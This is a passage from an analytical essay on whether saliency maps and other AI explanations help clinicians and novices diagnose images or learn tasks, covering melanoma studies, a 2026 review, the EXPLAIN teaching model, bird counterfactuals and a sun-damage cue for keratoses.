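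More experienced users of dermoscopy (examining skin through a special magnifier) gained slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely used it had the highest accuracy with the diagnoses alone and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. They may have been following a classifier that was better than they were until the explanations gave them something to disagree with, but the study did not test this.

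When participants and the classifier both diagnosed melanoma, trust was higher if the classifier listed the characteristics that the participants had chosen in the first round. The correlation was only 0.23, and for harmless moles it was slightly negative. One of the dermatologists who prepared the training data had labelled most of the harmless moles "melanoma simulator", so the classifier often gave that explanation, and many participants disagreed with it. Shared reasoning is a sensible basis for trust if it makes a diagnosis more likely to be right, but a doctor and a classifier can also both be wrong about the same feature.

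### A second melanoma study with a different result

A year later, a similar team found that explanations did improve accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) improved the classifier by also training it on images without marked characteristics. They then tracked dermatologists' eyes in two rounds, first with diagnoses alone and then with explanations.

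| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 116 | 76 |
| Images per participant | 15 | 16 |
| Balanced accuracy of the classifier | 81% | 86.5% |
| Participants' balanced accuracy with diagnoses only | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Participants' balanced accuracy with explanations | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| $p$-value for the difference | 0.34 | 0.013 |
| Participants who improved, got worse, stayed the same | 52, 34, 30 | 34, 20, 22 |
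| Characteristics shown | All that the classifier detected | Only the most certain |

An improvement of 2.8 percentage points on 16 images is a little under half an image per dermatologist. The researchers offer several possible reasons for finding an effect this time. The classifier was better, and it showed only its most certain explanation, which was more likely to be right and easier to take in. Participants also didn't have to rate their trust and confidence after each image.

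The order of the rounds may also have affected the results, because participants in both studies saw the same images each time and always saw the explanations last. The researchers cite evidence that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, but people can get better at a task without remembering individual images. In the 2024 study, participants did the task once before the round with diagnoses alone, so any benefit from first-time practice came before the comparison. In the 2025 study, practice could have contributed to the difference between the two rounds, and a control group that saw the diagnoses alone twice would have shown how much.

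The results may also be more alike than the $p$-values suggest, and a small benefit would fit both. Among participants whose accuracy changed, 60% improved in the first study and 63% in the second. The sign test used earlier for the husky study gives $p\approx0.07$ and $p\approx0.08$ for these counts. This test is cruder than the researchers' own because it ignores how much each person changed, but it gives no reason to think that explanations worked in one study and failed in the other. The 2024 paper also adjusted its $p$-values for multiple comparisons, while the 2025 paper mentions no such adjustment.

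The eye-tracking showed that dermatologists examined images more closely when they disagreed with the classifier. With diagnoses alone, their eyes paused an average of 19.6 times per image when they disagreed and 14.2 times when they agreed. With explanations, the figures were 22.7 and 16.7. These counts don't show whether the dermatologists were checking the explanation or just looking at the mole again. Ud Din and colleagues cite another eye-tracking study, by Nagendran and colleagues (2024), in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

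Neither melanoma study isolates the effect of the outlined regions, because participants always saw them together with the names of characteristics, as Chanda and colleagues acknowledged in 2024. The names might account for the whole benefit, and testing this would require a group that saw the names without the outlines. In addition, half of the lesions each participant saw were melanomas, whereas most moles that dermatologists examine in practice are harmless. A system that makes doctors more willing to diagnose melanoma could therefore do well in these studies and still lead to many unnecessary operations.

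### What the 2026 review found

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They found 51 studies, including 23 from 2025. Attribution methods appeared in 37, and Grad-CAM was the most common. The table shows how many studies explicitly measured each outcome, across all types of explanation.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
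|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Avoiding wrong AI advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first three rows mostly reflect clinicians' opinions, and clinicians can misjudge even their own understanding. In one of the studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an AI's explanations.

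The 23 positive results for decisions do not show how often maps improved them, because the review accepted studies that compared explained predictions with no AI at all, as well as studies that compared them with predictions alone. For example, it lists the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive effects, although it reports elsewhere that adding maps to the predictions made no significant difference.

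Several controlled studies that separated the effect of maps from that of predictions had discouraging results, according to the review. Natali and colleagues (2023) found that adding coloured maps to an AI's predictions did not make 16 orthopaedists more accurate. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer predictions, from confidence scores to maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians understood the detailed explanations less well than the simplest version of the AI, and were less accurate when using them.

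Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) studied 2,760 decisions that 92 radiologists made about mammograms. Heatmaps, alone or with numerical information, did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. The review left this study out of its main count because the researchers had designed the explanations by hand. For the same reason, a particular attribution method can't explain the result.

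A study by Bergomi and colleagues (2025) counts against maps less clearly than the review suggests. Ten clinicians followed an AI's predictions 86% of the time, even on deliberately misclassified cases. That rate is alarmingly high, but without the rate for the same predictions with no explanation, it doesn't show that the explanations were the cause.

The review describes explanations that make clinicians compare cases or weigh evidence as more promising. Its two positive results on helping clinicians avoid following wrong advice both came from Cabitza and colleagues. In one study, 16 readers saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. These explanations give clinicians something to reason about, which a highlighted region may not, but both studies were small.

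The review's strongest evidence for counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the image that would change the AI's prediction, comes from Mertes and colleagues (2022). They randomly assigned 118 people to see LIME maps, LRP maps or counterfactuals. Counterfactuals did better for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, as the review notes, so the result is weak evidence of how clinicians would respond.

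Two studies of prostate MRI allow a rough comparison between types of explanation. In a 2024 study by Gulum and colleagues, ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. In a 2023 study by Hamm and colleagues, seven radiologists understood and trusted explanations based on medical concepts, and scored the scans more accurately. The studies used different designs, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason their results differed.

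Much of this evidence is weak. The median study had ten clinicians, and the review judged only eight of its 51 studies to have a low risk of bias. It also criticises the lack of randomised controlled trials, but it does not include the study by Jabbour and colleagues, who randomly assigned 457 clinicians, or either of the melanoma studies. Only four of the reviewed studies tested explanations during real or nearly real encounters with patients, and the review found almost no evidence on whether patients were better off.

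## Whether maps can teach people the task itself

A clinician who diagnoses more accurately with a map on screen may be no better than before once the map is gone, so only a later test without maps can show whether she has learned anything.

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, show that the accuracy people gain from a classifier's help can disappear when its output is wrong. They asked 302 people, most of them dermatologists or trainees in dermatology, to diagnose pigmented skin lesions. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when participants could see the classifier's probabilities for seven possible diagnoses. In a follow-up with 155 people, genuine probabilities raised accuracy by a median of 9.5 percentage points, but probabilities altered to favour a random wrong diagnosis lowered it by a median of 6.3 points. Much of the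 improvement evidently came from following the classifier. The participants saw no maps, but a map can likewise help only while it is on screen.

There is more evidence that maps can help to teach skills that experts already have than that they reveal new cues. A birdwatcher who learns from a map to tell two warblers apart could have learned the same skill from an expert who pointed at the right feathers. A new cue might be a part of the image that dermatologists ignore, which a dermatologist could learn about from a map but not from her colleagues.

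### A model of the learner

*Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) describes EXPLAIN, a program that teaches people to classify images. It chooses the teaching images and shows a map of each one as feedback.

To choose well, the program needs a model of how people learn. In this model, a learner always holds one hypothesis, such as "viceroy butterflies have a band across the wing". She sees an image, guesses, and finds out the correct label. If her hypothesis gives the correct label, she keeps it. Otherwise she switches to another at random, favouring those that fit the images so far. Mac Aodha and colleagues took this model from an earlier teaching algorithm, STRICT, which gives learners only the correct labels as feedback.

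With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a hypothesis $h$ gives each image $x$ a score $h(x)$. The sign of the score is the predicted class and its size is the confidence. After the teaching images $T$, the probability that the learner switches to $h$ is

$$P(h\mid T)\;\propto\;P(h)\prod_{t:\,h\text{ wrong on }x_t}P(y_t\mid h,x_t),\qquad P(y_t\mid h,x_t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha h(x_t)y_t}} .$$

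Here $P(h)$ is the probability of hypothesis $h$ before teaching, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the learner penalises hypotheses that make mistakes. Confident mistakes count against a hypothesis more than less confident ones do.

EXPLAIN adds a factor for the map $e_t$ and another for the image:

$$E(e_t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{diff}(e_t)}},\qquad D(x_t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma\,\mathrm{dist}(x_t)}} .$$

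The factor $\mathrm{diff}$ measures how hard the map is to read, and $\mathrm{dist}$ measures how much the image differs from others of its class. Both factors lie between 0.5 and 1, and $\mathrm{diff}$ is smallest for clear maps and $\mathrm{dist}$ for typical images.

As printed, the paper's formula multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by these factors for every teaching image. That cannot change what the learner believes, because the factors don't depend on $h$ and cancel when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. But the paper also explains that a clear map should make the learner more confident in discounting hypotheses that disagree with the label. The factors therefore probably belong inside the product over mistakes:

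$$P(h\mid T)\;\propto\;P(h)\prod_{t:\,h\text{ wrong on }x_t}P(y_t\mid h,x_t)\,E(e_t)\,D(x_t).$$

Suppose a learner thinks a right rule and a wrong rule are equally likely, then sees an image whose label has probability $P(y_t\mid h,x_t)=0.27$ under the wrong rule (the numbers are invented, and the example ignores $D$). The label alone raises the probability of the right rule from 0.50 to $1/(1+0.27)\approx0.79$. Adding a very clear map, with $E=0.5$, raises it to $1/(1+0.135)\approx0.88$, while adding a confusing map, with $E=0.95$, raises it only to 0.80.

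The program picks teaching images one at a time. Each time, it adds the image that would most reduce the learner's expected error,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{err}\mid T]=\sum_h P(h\mid T)\,\mathrm{err}(h),$$

where $\mathrm{err}(h)$ is the share of all images that $h$ gets wrong. With more than two classes, it averages this error over the classes. STRICT selects images in much the same way but tends to pick oddities, which is why Mac Aodha and colleagues added the factor for typical images.

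Nobody knows which hypotheses a real learner is considering, so 100 simple linear classifiers stand in for them. The researchers built most of these from the features of a network trained on the same images. That network also supplies the maps, through class activation mapping. This resembles Grad-CAM but takes the weights for the feature maps $f^k$ directly from the network's last layer, so the value at position $j$ for the correct class $c$ is

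$$e(j)=\sum_k w_c^k f_j^k(x)+b_c .$$

After scaling the values to lie between 0 and 1, the program estimates the difficulty of a map with $J$ pixels from its entropy:

$$\mathrm{diff}(e)=-\frac{1}{J}\sum_j e(j)\log e(j).$$

A pixel adds nothing to this sum if its value is exactly 0 or 1, so a map with a sharply bounded highlight counts as easy even if the highlight is on the wrong part of the butterfly.

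### Butterflies, retinal scans and Chinese characters

Mac Aodha and colleagues tested the program on crowd workers with three sets of images. One contained 2,224 photographs of five butterfly species, three of which look much alike. Another contained 1,125 cross-sectional scans of the retina, which were normal or showed either macular oedema or subretinal fluid. The third contained 717 handwritten examples of three Chinese characters.

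The researchers randomly assigned each worker to a set of images and a teaching method, with about 40 people for each combination. Workers guessed the class of 20 teaching images and saw the correct label after each guess. Some also saw the map, which alternated with the plain image every half second. They then classified 20 more images without maps or feedback. The table gives their average accuracy on those, in per cent.

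| How the program chose teaching images | Feedback | Butterflies | Retinal scans | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Label | 65.2 | 51.1 | 47.1 |
| At random | Label and map | 67.3 | 62.6 | 58.9 |
| STRICT | Label | 65.0 | 64.6 | 51.9 |
| EXPLAIN | Label and map | 68.3 | 72.4 | 46.4 |

The effect of the maps is clearest where the program chose images at random, because the two groups then differed only in whether they saw maps. Maps added about 12 percentage points for retinal scans and for Chinese characters, but only 2 for butterflies. Comparing EXPLAIN with STRICT is less informative because EXPLAIN also chose different images.

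The paper reports no significance tests. If we assume individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the means of two groups of 40 would have a standard error of $20\sqrt{2/40}\approx4.5$ points. Chance could then easily explain the butterfly result, but probably not the other two.

On the Chinese characters, people taught by EXPLAIN did worst. Nearly everyone got the fourth teaching image wrong, which looked very different from the third although both showed the same character. Learners later did badly on the character for "grass", and the researchers suspect that this early example confused them. EXPLAIN gave everyone the same sequence of images, so a poorly chosen example affected the whole group.

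To find out whether the maps or the choice of images had caused the problem, Mac Aodha and colleagues asked crowd workers to group the characters by appearance and built new hypotheses from the groups. They also inspected all 717 maps and marked as bad the 128 that did not clearly highlight the parts that identify the character. With the new hypotheses and a penalty for choosing bad maps, EXPLAIN's learners scored 65.4% and STRICT's 53.1%. This supports the view that the choice of images caused the problem, though the researchers made these changes after seeing the first result. It also shows a weakness of automatic teaching, since 18% of the maps were bad and someone who knew the characters had to find them.

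These experiments give fairly good evidence that maps can help novices learn something experts already know. They don't show that a classifier's maps are better than an expert's. Mac Aodha and colleagues cite earlier work in which highlighting informative regions helped novices. Their own study had no group that saw highlights drawn by an expert. The classifier's practical advantage is that it needs only labelled images, while an expert would have to mark each picture by hand.

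The test images also came from the same collections as the teaching images, so people who had learned a spurious cue from the maps could still have scored well. Because the test came right after the lesson, it could not show what learners would remember a week later.

### Showing learners what separates two birds

An ordinary map of a bird often covers most of its body, and the maps for two similar species can look almost the same. Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), in *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, therefore combined several maps to find the parts that distinguish one species from another. If a learner mistakes species $A$ for species $B$, the value at each position is

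$$d=a_A\cdot\big(\max a_B-a_B\big)\cdot a_s ,$$

where $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the maps for the two species and $a_s$ is a map of the regions that make the classifier confident. Suppose that a bird's throat and back both have a value of 0.8 in the map for the correct species and 0.9 in the confidence map (invented numbers). In the map for the wrong species, the throat has 0.1, the back has 0.7 and the maximum is 1. The throat then gets $0.8\times0.9\times0.9\approx0.65$ and the back gets $0.8\times0.3\times0.9\approx0.22$, so the throat stands out.

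The program makes a matching map for a picture of the species that the learner chose. With two kinds of albatross, for example, it highlighted the throat and bill in both pictures. From these, a learner could see that the Laysan albatross has a white throat and a yellow bill, while the sooty albatross has a black throat and bill. Wang and Vasconcelos call this a counterfactual explanation because it shows what would have to be different for the other answer to be right.

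One study tested whether highlighting the distinguishing regions of pictures could teach people to tell hooded warblers from Kentucky warblers, which they can't do by colour alone. Before the lesson, every participant answered "Don't know" to all 20 test questions. The lesson showed ten pairs of birds with the distinguishing regions highlighted and the rest of each picture darkened. Participants then classified 20 birds without highlighting. They scored 95% on average, compared with 77% for people who had seen the pictures with nothing darkened and 60% for people who had seen random regions highlighted.

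The fairest comparison is with the whole pictures, which gives an advantage of 18 percentage points. Highlighting random regions led to lower scores than no highlighting, presumably because the darkness hid the useful parts of the bird. The account of the experiment gives neither the number of participants nor a significance test, so it is hard to know how far to trust the scores. *SCOUT* (2020) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with identical scores, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

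The experiment also had no group that learned from ordinary maps. An earlier bird-teaching study by Goyal and colleagues, *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), did compare counterfactual explanations with Grad-CAM maps. The counterfactual ones were better at a confidence level of only 51%, which is no real evidence of a difference. Test accuracy was 72.4% with counterfactual explanations and 61.7% with none, a difference that reached a confidence level of 87%, short of the usual 95%. Wang and Vasconcelos describe this method of teaching as "much more effective" than telling learners whether they were right, which is too strong for these results. They rightly criticise the study for putting boxes around the important regions but leaving the rest of the picture visible, so people could have learned from cues outside the boxes.

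Müller concludes that maps consistently help people learn new categories, based on the studies by Mac Aodha and colleagues and by Wang and Vasconcelos. This conclusion leaves out the weaker results of Goyal and colleagues. "Consistently" is also too strong for EXPLAIN, given its first result with Chinese characters.

Müller also describes a 2019 study by Puri and colleagues, in which maps were meant to help experienced chess players choose their moves. One kind of map helped, but two others made the players do worse. Players could miss something important when a map didn't highlight it. Highlighting random parts of a warbler had a similar effect, and in both cases people might have done better by looking at everything. Because the study tested help with choosing a move, even the successful maps don't show that players became better at finding the important squares by themselves.

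### The skin around the lesion

Tschandl and colleagues used maps to look for a cue that people were missing. They knew from earlier work that people often misdiagnosed pigmented actinic keratoses, growths caused by long exposure to sunlight, and that classifiers were much better at recognising them. To find out why, they computed Grad-CAM maps for all their training images and used hand-drawn outlines to separate each lesion from the surrounding skin. They then divided the map's average brightness on that skin by its average brightness on the lesion. The ratio was 0.48 for keratoses and 0.32 for the other diagnoses. The maps were still brighter on the lesion, but the surrounding skin seemed to count for more when the classifier diagnosed a keratosis.

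The researchers explained that skin around a keratosis always has chronic sun damage, while skin around other lesions may not. Doctors already knew that sunlight causes keratoses, so the maps did not reveal a new medical fact. The researchers suspected that people concentrate on the lesion and so overlook useful evidence beside it. In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, they credit a paper recommended by a reviewer with the idea that seemingly irrelevant parts of a scene can matter.

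Researchers tested the cue on 189 fourth-year medical students who had not yet learned to detect skin cancer. After a 30-minute introduction to dermoscopy, the students diagnosed 25 images, six of which showed keratoses. The lecturer then told them to look for sun damage in the surrounding skin, and they diagnosed the same images again. The share of keratoses they recognised rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. Across all seven diagnoses, the share of correct answers rose from 55.2% to 59.1%, with a mean improvement of 3.7 percentage points.

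The study describes no control group, so a second look at the same images might seem to explain the improvement. The overall score makes this less likely. Keratoses made up six of the 25 images, so the improvement on them alone should have raised the overall score by about

$$14.8\times\frac{6}{25}\approx3.6$$

points. That is almost the whole increase, which means that scores on the other 19 images hardly changed on average. Practice should have improved those as well. If the students had merely started to answer "keratosis" more often, their scores on the other images should have fallen. The lecturer's advice is the most likely cause, although the average could hide gains on some diagnoses and losses on others.

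What the students learned may be less useful in a clinic. The test images came from a benchmark of 1,511 images, including 928 from a hospital department in Vienna and 267 from a practice in Queensland whose patients typically had chronic sun damage. If a large share of the keratoses came from Queensland, sun damage would partly indicate where a picture was taken. Students who relied on it would do well on the benchmark but might do badly in Queensland, where people with harmless moles often have sun-damaged skin too. The researchers could check this by testing the advice on patients from a single clinic.

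### From a bright patch to a lesson

The students in Vienna did not need to see a map. The maps had helped the researchers form a hypothesis, which the lecturer then passed on in a sentence. The maps alone could not show that the cue was worth teaching, because a map can also highlight a spurious cue, such as the snow behind the wolves. Tschandl and colleagues could defend their cue because they knew how sunlight causes keratoses.

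They could also name what they saw. If the bright skin had looked normal to them, they could have told students where to look but not what to look for. The students might still have learned something from many labelled examples, as Mac Aodha's learners did with retinal scans, because people can sometimes classify images correctly without being able to state a rule. But a dermatologist who can't describe a cue will find it hard to check the cue or explain it to a colleague.

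Once the cue has a name, researchers can test separately whether the classifier uses it and whether it is true of patients. To test the classifier, they could edit the sun damage out of the images and see whether the score for keratosis falls. Tschandl and colleagues did not report such a test, so the classifier may have responded to something else in the surrounding skin, such as its colour. To test whether the cue is true of patients, researchers would compare skin around keratoses with skin around other lesions, without using the classifier. A teacher needs only this second result, because if it supports the cue, sun damage would be worth teaching even if the classifier had used skin colour instead.

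Someone who learns to predict a classifier's answers has not necessarily learned to do the task. In the leaf task described earlier, people became better at predicting which plant family a classifier would choose. They may also have learned to identify the leaves it classified correctly, but anyone who learned to predict it well would have learned its mistakes too. To find out whether people had learned to identify leaves or only to predict the classifier, the researchers would have to test them, without maps, on leaves that the classifier gets wrong and mark their answers against a botanist's.
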